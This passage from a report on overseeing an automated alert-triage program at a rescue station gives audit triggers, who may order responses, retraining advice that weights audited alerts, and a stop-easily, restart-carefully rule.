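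A first alarm should therefore lead to a small check, such as reviewing another 200 alerts. If five or more of those are real, the probability that the share of real alerts has risen is about 84%. At a share of 3%, reviewing the whole band costs less than closing it, based on the costs the managers agreed earlier.

| Trigger | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more real alerts in the monthly sample of 100 | Review another 200 within two weeks | Any officer on duty |
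| Five or more real alerts among those 200 | Send the whole low band to officers and look for the cause | Duty manager |
| Two or more real alerts among 20 from one beacon model | Send every alert from that model to officers | Any officer on duty |
| Officers keep fewer than half of their right first judgements when the program is wrong | Schedule practice without the program, in case they are losing skill, and review the screen | Station managers |
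| The cause is known and the station has followed up enough examples of it | Retrain the program and run it silently before using it | Station managers, with the supplier |
| Displayed scores don't match recalculated ones | Stop the program from closing or launching for any alert | Any officer on duty |

Retraining only on alerts that led to launches can preserve the fault it is supposed to fix. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes training only on accepted cases as a naive solution. If the old version closed the alerts from one beacon model, the new version would have almost no examples of that beacon model and could repeat the mistake. The training data should include the 100 audited alerts, each counted seven times because it represents seven alerts in the band.

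Stopping the program should be easier than restarting it. An officer who sees wrong scores at night should be able to stop automatic decisions at once and explain in the morning. The program should restart only after the managers and someone who works for neither the station nor the supplier have seen the results of a new audit and agreed. While it is stopped, officers would have to review the 700 low-band alerts themselves, which would take nearly 120 hours a month, so the managers need to arrange cover for those shifts in advance.
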